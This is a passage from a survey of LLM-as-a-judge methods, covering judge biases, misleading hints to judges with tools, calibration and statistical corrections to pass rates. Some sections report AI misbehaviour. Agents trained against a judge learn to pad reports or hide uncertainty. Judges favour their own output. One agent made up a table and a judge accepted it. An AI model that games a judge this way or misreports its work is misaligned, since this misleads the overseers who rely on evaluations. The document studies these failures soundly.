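- Putting several criteria into one call saves money, because the judge reads the output only once. On reports, this changed the scores little. On coding runs, every model did worse once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points.
- Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped, mostly on coding runs. Three to five votes gave nearly all of the gain, since further votes can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.
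- A prompt that demanded explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points on coding runs but lowered Kimi K2.6 by 9.2.

The evidence is thin for the paper's conclusion that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six on coding runs, and its score still moved by 9 points. If the subset has the same proportion of unmet criteria as the full set, it contains only about 29 for coding, so a few changed verdicts can move the score by several points. It is safer to test a judge's prompt on labelled examples from the intended use.

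### From verdicts to totals

If a judge is right 90% of the time on each criterion and its errors are independent, the chance that it judges all 20 criteria on a list correctly is $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$. At 95% accuracy, the chance is 36%. This matters when each verdict has consequences, for example if a company sends every failed safety criterion to an engineer.

The total is more reliable because a criterion wrongly judged met can offset one wrongly judged unmet. If the 20 criteria are worth one point each and the output meets 10 of them, the judge's total is correct on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and is exactly right 31% of the time.

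The errors offset each other less well when the output is very good or very bad. If it meets $m$ criteria, the expected total is

$$0.9m + 0.1(20 - m) = 2 + 0.8m.$$

An output that meets 18 criteria gets 16.4 points on average, and one that meets only 2 gets 3.6. The judge still tends to rank the two correctly, but it shrinks the gap between them from 16 points to 12.8. An agent that improves from meeting 10 criteria to meeting 18 appears to gain only 6.4 points instead of 8.

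A strict judge is worse in this respect. Suppose it identifies every unmet criterion but rejects 20% of the met ones. Its balanced accuracy is still 90%, but all its errors lower the score, so an output that meets all 20 criteria gets 16 points on average. Errors on the same output are also unlikely to be independent, since a judge that misreads one passage may give several wrong verdicts. That makes a completely correct list more likely than 12%, but it also makes large errors in the total more likely. Unequal weights add to the problem, as the airline's refund criterion showed.

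### When good criteria are hard to write

For some kinds of work, experts have no agreed list of requirements. Research proposals are an example, because their value depends on results that don't exist yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as why a defence that passes its tests fails against new attacks. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and four of them scored the proposals for each question.

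Even with written criteria, the researchers' preferences at first matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading the proposal. After the discussion, agreement with colleagues outside it rose from 59% to 68% on judgments made with strong confidence, but fell from 53% to 49% over all judgments. Selecting the confident judgments therefore mattered at least as much as the discussion.

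For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. After they limited how often a proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained. They estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time. They calculated this by drawing a score for each proposal from researchers outside the discussion and checking which proposal scored higher. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

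The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%. With 92 pairs, a score between roughly 40% and 60% could come from guessing. Models that lead on agent benchmarks, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance. Seeing the researchers' criteria helped most of the models, raising Fable 5 from 46% to 60%.

The models did not always follow those criteria. The instructions asked graders not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway when both proposals responded to the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs written for different questions, but its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. Removing the question from the prompt improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Changing the prompt may therefore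 reduce this kind of error more than using a stronger model.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objects that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and the models couldn't search the web. Longer reasoning helped at least one model: Fable 5 scored 48% at low effort and 60% at the highest. The 77% measures how well quick expert opinions agree, and a proposal that looks weak after ten minutes might still lead to the better research.

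## Biases of LLM judges

Random errors in a judge's verdicts partly cancel out over many outputs, but biases do not. Suppose a judge tends to choose whichever answer it reads second, and one of two booking agents always comes second. Comparing the agents on 10,000 tasks instead of 100 would only make the biased result look more certain. To isolate a bias, researchers usually change something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers, and count how often the verdict changes.

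### The order of the answers

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, the pairs of chatbot answers that Zheng and colleagues had collected. They showed the judges each pair in both orders. A judge that ignores order chooses the first answer half the time, so they define position bias as the distance from one half:

$$b = \bigl|\Pr(\text{the first answer wins}) - 0.5\bigr|.$$

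| Judge | Position bias |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.015 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 |

When Qwen 3 8B was the judge, answers in one of the two positions won about 69% of the time. Stronger models tend to have less of this position bias, but GPT-5.4 has more of it than GPT-4o-mini (0.047), a small model from 2024.

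The measured bias can be small even when many verdicts depend on order. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders and its verdict depends on the order for 20 of them. If it chooses the answer shown second every time in those 20 pairs, the answer shown first wins 80 of the 200 comparisons and the bias is 0.10. If it chooses the answer shown first in both orders for ten of those pairs and the answer shown second in both orders for the other ten, the bias is 0, although 20 pairs still have no stable winner. If there are no ties, a bias of $b$ means that the verdict depends on order for at least a fraction $2b$ of the pairs. This minimum is 38% for Qwen 3 8B and 17% for GPT-5.4.

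Repeating the comparison in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest position biases, yet their agreement with their own earlier verdicts was above 0.95, where 1 is perfect. A majority vote over repeated calls in the same order would keep the bias.

Position bias also depends on the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared three judges on news summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts in 908 cases and favoured the second summary in 794 of them. GPT-4o-mini did so in 329 cases and favoured the second in 273. On MT-Bench, these two judges had almost the same position bias. A developer therefore has to measure position bias on the outputs the judge will grade.

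The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts conflict. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which swapping raised a judge's consistency from roughly 60% to 85%. Swapping doubles the number of judge calls and doesn't show which answer is better when the verdicts conflict. Leaving those pairs undecided is often acceptable because position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

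Scoring each answer separately prevents bias from the order of the answers, but the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores and the criteria can still affect the judgment. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studies this form of position bias. As a remedy, it tests rotating the list of scores so that each score appears equally often in each position, then combining the judgments.

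### Length, style and hedging

Norman and colleagues found almost no bias towards longer answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, while work from 2023 had reported a large effect. The new values are suspiciously small, because with 2,391 pairs even a judge that ignored length would typically show a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02 by chance. Something in the calculation may cancel the effect. A correlation also can't distinguish a bias towards length from a justified preference for answers that are longer because they contain more.

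A cleaner test of length bias is to add repeated sentences to a good answer, which makes it longer and worse. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tried this on a small scale with Qwen2.5-7B, which chose the padded version in 3 of 40 comparisons in English and 10 of 40 in Hindi. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of the four judges it compared, but not in Skywork. The bias has probably shrunk since 2023, but these results don't support treating it as solved.

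*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 research in which judges favoured stylised answers and marked down answers that expressed uncertainty. Marking down uncertainty could penalise agents that report their confidence honestly. For example, an agent that says it hasn't checked whether the fare allows changes may score lower than one that sounds sure, unless a criterion gives credit for the admission.

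One way to correct for length is to fit a statistical model that predicts the judge's choices partly from the difference in length, then use it to estimate which answer the judge would choose if both were equally long. This also removes some of the credit a longer answer deserves for covering more. For agent runs, it may be simpler to pad some good reports with repetition and check whether their scores rise.

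### A model's preference for its own output

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) found that models could recognise their own news summaries and preferred them, and that the two tendencies were correlated. Many later papers cite this as evidence that a model shouldn't grade itself, though a strong model may choose its own answers because they are better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that an ordinary win rate can't distinguish this from favouritism.

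Restricting the test to cases where the judge's own answer is worse removes that explanation but leaves another. A model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one, so it may choose its own wrong answer about as often as anyone else's. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference answer. They measured the difference

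$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{judge chooses its own worse answer}) - \Pr(\text{judge chooses another model's worse answer}).$$

For example, Llama-3.3-70B got 58 questions wrong in a sample from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When it compared wrong answers with right ones, it gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65% and other models' wrong answers 42%. Favouritism can therefore account for at most 23 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 0.3 points.

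Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed about 90% of the measured self-preference. The average understates the problem for some models because it includes many cases where the difference fell below zero. For Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model in the test, the control removed only 60 to 69% and left 10 to 20 points on three sets of questions.

Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the original news-summary experiment. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models' inferior summaries. This result weakens the best-known evidence for self-preference, although GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior and its labels could be wrong. All the judges in this study are now old models.

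Newer evidence suggests that some favouritism remains. In medical question answering, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. Neither result rules out the explanation that Roytburg and colleagues tested. A model that misses the main finding when writing a report may also fail to notice that a human report includes it.

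How much hiding the author's name reduces self-preference depends on what the judge grades. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models grade selections instead of written text, so there was no writing style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the selections had no authorship labels. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as someone else's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

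In the medical study, where the answers were free text, revealing the authors reduced the effect by only about 8%. The two findings are consistent if self-preference in written answers comes mostly from the text itself. A model would rate highly the style and facts it uses in its own answers, and these remain when the author's name is removed.

Written criteria don't eliminate self-preference either. In the medical study, removing them did not change self-preference in a way that suggests they guard against it, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* cites work that found self-preference even with fully objective criteria. When Roytburg and colleagues asked judges to reason first, the results were inconsistent, and some Qwen models became more biased.

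Using a different model as the judge removes the direct conflict of interest, but *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models from their own family and unrelated models that behave similarly. Changing the judge won't help if the problem is general leniency. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, reviewing agents were overconfident about patches from other models too.

### Criteria that share a prompt

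Written criteria introduce their own biases. If an airline's judge checks in a single LLM call whether the customer consented and whether the agent made a forbidden refund promise, its verdict on consent should not depend on the question about refunds. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested for such dependence on health advice from *HealthBench*, with up to ten criteria per answer. The judges graded each criterion in a separate call, then all of an answer's criteria in one call.

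For Qwen3-32B, the two methods agreed on 89% of the criteria, but they agreed on every criterion for only 36% of the answers. If each of ten verdicts independently had an 89% chance of staying the same, all ten would stay the same for $0.89^{10} \approx 31\%$ of the answers. This is close to the observed 36%, so the changes seem to be spread across many answers rather than concentrated in a few difficult ones. Ordinary randomness explains little of the disagreement, since the judges gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when given the same prompt again.

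Peng and colleagues found that judging several criteria in one call hardly changed judges' accuracy on research reports. Both findings can be true, because accuracy stays the same if as many verdicts change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A single airline run could still pass or fail because of an unrelated criterion in the same call.

Separate calls avoid the interference but take more compute. The alternative is to train the judge so that its joint verdicts match its separate ones. On scientific questions, this raised the share of answers on which Qwen3-8B's joint and separate verdicts fully agreed from 22% to 59%. For Qwen3-32B on *HealthBench*, the share stayed at 36%. The training uses no outside labels, so it can make a judge more consistent without correcting mistakes in its separate verdicts.

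### Criteria whose wording predicts the verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) trained small classifiers to predict a judge's verdict from the criterion alone, without the answer. The predictions were better than chance on both health advice and research questions. This doesn't necessarily show bias, because even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable if most answers met "recommends seeing a doctor" and few met "gives the correct starting dose".

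In a second, more direct experiment, the researchers used a model to write two answers for each criterion, one that met it and one that did not. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the expected opposite verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When the researchers instead reversed the meaning of the criterion and kept the answer, the verdict changed as expected in 17% of cases for answers by Gemma and 32% for answers by Llama.

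These figures are probably a poor guide to current judges. Qwen2.5-7B is small and old, and another 7-billion-parameter model wrote the reversed answers and criteria, so some may not have been true opposites. Peng and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B, a newer small judge, had a balanced accuracy of 88% on reports. If equal numbers of criteria were met and unmet, a judge that accurate would get both versions right in at least $2 \times 0.88 - 1 = 76\%$ of pairs.

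The test is useful for any judge. A developer can write one answer that clearly meets a criterion and one that clearly doesn't, and rewrite the criterion if both get the same verdict. For example, if the judge accepts both a run where the customer explicitly said yes and one where they didn't, the criterion isn't measuring consent.

### Scales that run the other way

If a judge follows the descriptions on a scale, it shouldn't matter whether 5 or 1 means "excellent". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers but kept the descriptions, then converted each reversed score $s$ on a five-point scale back to $6 - s$. Judges sometimes give different scores when given the same prompt twice, so the researchers also ran the normal scale twice and measured how much lower agreement was between the normal and reversed scales than between the two normal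 runs. The table shows the results for news summaries.

| Judge | Same score, normal scale twice | Same score, normal and reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 81% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 78% | 3 points |

Gemma-4-31B repeats its scores almost perfectly but is much more sensitive than GPT-5.4 to the direction of the scale. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversing the scale lowered agreement further in 34 of 35 combinations, and by more than two percentage points in 30. Most judges were least affected when checking a summary's facts against the source text, and more affected when rating coherence and relevance, which require an overall impression.

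Averaging the normal and converted scores helps a little. It improved accuracy in 17 of 21 tests on pairs of answers, nine of them by a statistically clear margin. For example, gpt-oss-120B rose from 85.2% to 88.5% on RewardBench. Some of the gain may come from fewer ties. The method also takes twice as many calls to the judge. Yes-or-no criteria have no numerical scale to reverse, which is one reason to prefer them, although Kim and colleagues didn't test them.

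### False hints to judges that can use tools

A judge with tools can query the database or run the tests itself instead of relying on the agent's account. Brown and colleagues tested whether these checks protect a judge from misleading hints. In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge queried the database, found all 200 records and answered with 0.99 confidence that the run had succeeded. The researchers then repeated the test with a false note saying that an expert had verified that the agent failed. The judge made similar checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it deferred to the expert and answered with 0.70 confidence that the run had failed.

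The two numbers are confidences in opposite verdicts. Read as the probability that the migration succeeded, the judge's estimate fell from 0.99 to 0.30.

The full study covered four judges and five sets of tasks, including database work, file management, web research and software repair. The hint always contradicted the verdict the judge had reached without it. A confident hint attributed to an expert overturned an average of 31% of correct verdicts across judges and task sets, and about a quarter of all correct verdicts when counted together. A weak hint, from someone who said they had only skimmed the run, overturned 11% on average.

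Hints can also lead a judge to correct a wrong verdict. The table shows each judge's accuracy without hints, with hints only where they mislead, and with hints that contradict every verdict, right or wrong.

| Judge | No hint | Misleading hints only | All verdicts contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
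| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

The judge that was most accurate without hints became the least accurate with misleading ones. Sonnet 4.6's advantage may be partly an artefact, because about half of the cases were software repairs it had made itself. In those cases, the hint overturned only 3% of its correct verdicts, which Brown and colleagues note would fit a preference for its own work.

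In 67 to 75% of their harmful changes, the two Claude judges had investigated properly and reached the right conclusion before reversing it. The other judges more often invented evidence or stopped checking too early. For example, one judge, given a hint that the work was complete, looked only at a 12-row table the agent had made up. Without the hint, the same judge had also queried the real table of about 300,000 employees and found that the agent had never used it.

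Claude judges that took more steps were also more likely to follow the hint. This doesn't show that investigating more makes a judge follow the hint, because difficult cases may both take more steps and leave the judge less certain. But it suggests that telling the judge to investigate more is a poor way to reduce this bias.

Changing what the judge reads works better. In tests with Sonnet 4.6, adding one line saying that earlier reviews may be unreliable cut the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%, but also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the hint corrected from 30% to 12%. The wording of the hint also matters. Sonnet marked 65% of the error types it had previously left unmarked when a note stated that the run contained them, and 22% when the note was worded as a request to check for them. If a company wants its judge to use an earlier review, it should therefore present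 the review as something to check, or leave out the earlier verdict.

People also tend to follow a computer's recommendation. Brown and colleagues cite research on this automation bias, including in medical decisions under time pressure. A human reviewer who sees the judge's verdict before reading the agent's work may simply agree with it, so it is safer to show the verdict afterwards.

### Shared blind spots

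Circularity means that the judge and the system it grades share gaps in knowledge, so the judge approves the system's mistakes. For example, if an airline's LLM agent wrongly tells a customer that every fare allows free changes, a judge built on the same model may have the same gap and mark the answer correct. This can happen even if the judge neither recognises the agent's work nor favours it.

For example, suppose 20 of 100 runs are wrong, and a judge accepts all 80 correct runs and catches 90% of the errors. It passes 82 runs, close to the true 80. If half of the errors instead come from a false belief that the judge shares, it passes all ten of those and one of the other ten, which raises the agent's measured success rate to 91%.

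Roytburg and colleagues count such mistakes as poor judgment instead of self-preference, because the judge also accepts them from other models. This control is correct for measuring favouritism, and it removes 90% of the measured bias. But the judge still makes these mistakes, so a company that relies on it still gets wrong verdicts.

*Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, a post on a University of New Hampshire website, argues that circularity makes judges based on a single prompt ineffective and that better written criteria cannot fix this. It gives no figures, and the claim is too broad because the post's own remedy is a kind of written criteria. Human experts list the facts an answer must contain, and the judge only checks whether they are there. Since the knowledge comes from people, even a judge that is wrong about the fares can check the agent's claim against the criteria. If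 the same model writes the criteria, it may include its own mistake in them.

A judge from another company can catch some errors that the agent's own model would miss, but the two models may share other errors if they were trained on similar data. Checks that don't depend on a model's knowledge, such as inspecting the booking database, avoid this problem for the facts they cover.

### Judges as training rewards

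Developers also use judges' scores to train models. The model attempts a task several times, the judge scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. This extends reinforcement learning to tasks that no program can check, but it also reinforces behaviour that the judge mistakenly scores highly.

Write the judge's score as $S = Q + E$, where $Q$ is the real quality of an output and $E$ is the judge's error, both measured from their averages. If the two are independent and normally distributed with variances $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$, the expected quality of an output with score $s$ is

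$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}\, s.$$

If the judge's errors and the outputs' true quality have equal variance, an output that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. As the model improves, its outputs may become more similar in quality while the judge's errors stay as large. If the errors then have four times the variance of quality, an output that scores 2 points above average is on average only 0.4 points better.

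A judge's random errors slow training down, but its biases change what the model learns, even if the model has no information about the judge. Suppose a judge adds half a point to padded reports. This may not change which agent wins a single evaluation. But in training, whenever two attempts are otherwise equal, the padded one scores higher, so the model learns to pad every report. A judge that marks down hedging would teach an agent to hide its uncertainty, and a judge that makes the same mistake about fares as the agent would reinforce that mistake.

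Training can therefore also make the judge less accurate than it was in earlier tests, because the model produces more of the outputs that the judge overrates. Brown and colleagues cite 2026 work on coding agents in which even purpose-built verifiers became less robust as the model trained against them.

It helps to reduce a judge's biases before using it to train a model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes training judges with a reward for verdicts that are correct and stay the same when the answers swap places. A developer can also score the model's outputs with a second judge, from another model family, that isn't used in training. If the second judge's scores stop rising while the reward keeps going up, the model is probably learning to raise the first judge's scores without improving its answers. The comparison can't reveal an error that both judges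 reward, so people still need to grade a sample of the outputs during training.

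## How certain a judge's verdict is, and correcting it with human labels

A judge's verdict is also the output of a language model, so a company can't assume it is right. If the company wants to act on one verdict, for example by reversing a refund, it needs a confidence score for that verdict. If it only wants to report how often its agent passes, such as in 70% of runs, it needs an accurate average, which it can correct without knowing which verdicts are wrong. It needs some human labels in either case.

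### Judges' confidence in single verdicts

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. They measured a judge's confidence in three ways: the percentage it stated with its verdict, the share of ten repeated votes that went to the winning answer, and the token probability of the verdict.

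| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, ten votes | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77–85% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 | 0.35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 50–51% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 27–28% | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, so either the wrong answers mislead GPT-4.1-nano or the scoring requires more than one right choice per pair. In the second case, part of the measured overconfidence comes from the scoring. GPT-4.1's stated confidence still helped to rank its verdicts by reliability, since the model was right on 83% of pairs when its stated confidence was within ten points of 0 or 100, compared with 63% overall.

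For most of the judges in the table, the share of agreeing votes was a worse guide than a single stated percentage. GPT-4o was right on half the pairs, but its ECE of 0.47 implies that about 97% of its votes on an average pair went the same way. Voting corrects only errors that vary from one vote to the next, as with repeated samples of an answer. If a judge is right 70% of the time, the majority of 11 votes is right 92% of the time if the votes are independent, but only 70% if the judge makes the same mistakes every time.

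Repeated votes clearly improved calibration for DeepSeek-R1, two smaller models trained on its outputs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four reason before answering, so each vote may involve fresh reasoning that avoids an earlier mistake. But repeated votes didn't help o3-mini or Qwen3-235B, which also reason before answering.

A majority vote across different judges reached 80% accuracy with an ECE of 0.11. Tian and colleagues then had one model read the other judges' verdicts and explanations before deciding. When that model was Qwen3-235B, accuracy rose to 86% and ECE fell to 0.06. Qwen3-235B overruled the majority correctly on 34 pairs and wrongly on 12, while GPT-4o did so correctly on 6 and wrongly on 112. Ten votes from DeepSeek-R1 alone did almost as well as the best panel, with 85% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07.

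Another approach is to test whether a judge holds to its verdict when it reads an argument for a different one. In the method of Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, the judge writes an argument for each possible rating. It then rates the output again after reading each argument, and the method averages the probabilities:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p(\text{rating } i \mid \text{argument for rating } j).$$

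Suppose the judge must choose between "met" and "not met". If it gives "met" a probability of 0.95 after the argument for it and 0.85 after the argument against it, the average is 0.90. If the second probability is 0.05, the average is 0.50 because the judge follows whichever argument it is given. A verdict counts as certain if exactly one rating's average reaches a threshold and the judge originally chose that rating.

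With Llama-3-70B as the judge, accuracy on TruthfulQA was 91% for certain verdicts, 50% for the others and 78% overall, which implies that about two thirds of the verdicts were certain. On a set of five-point ratings, the certain ones were always right but made up less than 10% of the total. On news summaries, accuracy was 26% for certain ratings and 25% overall. Wagner and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each dataset and model, so results on new data would probably be worse. For a five-point scale, the method takes 5 arguments and 25 further calls. It also needs token probabilities, despite the paper's title.

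### Accepting some verdicts and escalating the rest

Labelled examples can set a safe threshold even for an overconfident score, as Geifman and El-Yaniv showed with an image classifier. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, accept a judge's preference between two answers only if its confidence $c$ reaches a threshold $\lambda$. They choose $\lambda$ so that

$$\Pr(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid c \ge \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

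where $\alpha$ is the rate of disagreement the user will tolerate. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect about 500 pairs with human preferences and run the judge on them.
2. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and count how many accepted verdicts disagree with the human preference.
3. Compute an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, using the binomial distribution and a chosen error probability $\delta$.
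4. Lower the threshold step by step and keep the last value before this limit exceeds $\alpha$.

Suppose $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1 and the judge accepts 200 pairs at some threshold. With 12 disagreements, the observed rate is 6% and the upper limit is about 9%, so the threshold passes. With 16 disagreements, the observed rate of 8% is still below 10%, but the upper limit is about 11%, so the threshold fails. The margin between the observed rate and the upper limit protects against a labelled set that happens to contain unusually few disagreements. The guarantee holds for at least 90% of the labelled sets a user might draw, whereas conformal filtering of claims gives a guarantee only on average over such sets.

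When a judge's confidence is too low, the pair goes to a stronger judge, and if no judge's confidence is high enough, it goes to a person. The experiments used Mistral-7B first, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4-turbo. The table shows how many pairs the judges decided and how often they met the target over 1,000 random splits of the data.

| How to accept verdicts | Chat answers, target 85%: decided | Target met | Summaries, target 90%: decided | Target met |
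|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all from GPT-4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Accept if GPT-4's confidence reaches the target | 95% | 0.1% | 90% | 42% |
| Fit GPT-4's threshold to the labels, with no margin | 61% | 54% | 58% | 48% |
| Full procedure with three judges | 63% | 91% | 56% | 91% |

The full procedure met its target about as often as promised, but left 37 to 44% of the pairs to people. It still worked when the labelled answers came from different models than the new ones, although it then decided slightly fewer pairs.

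The number of pairs a judge can decide depends on how well its confidence ranks them. Jung and colleagues show the judge a few examples of one person's preferences, repeat this with examples from others, and average the resulting probabilities. For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of chat answers, this reduced ECE from 0.22 with ordinary token probabilities to 0.10, and raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72. But examples with random labels gave nearly the same results, an ECE of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.71, so most of the improvement seems to come from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating different people.

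Five such prompts per pair also made the procedure cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one prompt, it cost 0.66 times as much as that GPT-4 baseline and decided 61% of the chat pairs instead of 63%. These judges are now old, but newer work such as *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) still uses the idea of accepting confident verdicts and escalating the others.

A company shouldn't calculate an agent's pass rate from the accepted verdicts alone, because they leave out the cases that the judges found hardest.

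### Correcting a pass rate for known error rates

An average over all verdicts includes the hard cases, but also the judge's errors. Let $\theta$ be the true share of good outputs, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity (the share of good outputs it passes) and $q_0$ its specificity (the share of bad outputs it fails). The judge passes good outputs at rate $q_1$ and bad ones at rate $1 - q_0$, so the observed pass rate is

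$$p = \theta q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}.$$

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, an observed pass rate of 50% means a true rate of $0.3/0.7 \approx 43\%$. Of 100 outputs, the judge passes about 39 of the 43 good ones and 11 of the 57 bad ones. Its pass rate is too high when the true rate is below 67% and too low when the true rate is above that.

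Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges and add a confidence interval. In practice, the error rates are estimates from human labels. With $n$ judged outputs, $m_1$ labelled good ones and $m_0$ labelled bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

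$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_1+q_0-1)^2}.$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side of the estimate, with small adjustments for limited samples. For 1,000 judged outputs and 100 labels of each kind, the example gives 43% plus or minus 9 percentage points. An unlimited number of judged outputs would reduce the margin only to 7 points, because the error rates would remain uncertain.

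A company could instead use the 200 labels to measure the agent's pass rate directly, without a judge, which would also give a margin of about 7 points. Lee and colleagues show that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both before this correction can beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena preferences met the condition for an advantage, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

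### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average without estimating sensitivity and specificity. It measures how far the judge's mean differs from the human mean on labelled outputs and subtracts this difference from the judge's mean on the unlabelled ones. Suppose a judge passes 80% of 1,000 unlabelled outputs. On 100 labelled ones, it passes 78% and people pass 70%. The estimate is

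$$0.80 + (0.70 - 0.78) = 0.72.$$

If $S$ is the human label and $\tilde{S}$ the judge's verdict, with $N$ unlabelled and $n$ labelled outputs, the variance is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\tilde{S})}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(\tilde{S} - S)}{n}.$$

If the judge wrongly passes ten of the labelled outputs and wrongly fails two, the 95% margin is 7.1 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for the 100 human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ takes a weighted average of this estimate and the human mean, with the weight on the first set to minimise the variance. Here that weight is 0.71, and the margin falls to 6.6 points. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the human labels, the weight would be 0, leaving only the human mean.

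The two corrections make different assumptions about the labelled outputs. Suppose people labelled outputs from a period when the agent succeeded 70% of the time, and it now succeeds 50% of the time. If the judge's sensitivity stays at 0.9 and its specificity at 0.8, it passes 69% of the old outputs and 55% of the new ones. Prediction-powered inference gives $0.55 + (0.70 - 0.69) = 0.56$, which is too high, while the error-rate formula gives the correct $(0.55 - 0.2)/0.7 = 0.50$. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason. But the formula assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, which is doubtful when the outputs come from different systems.

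### When error rates differ between systems

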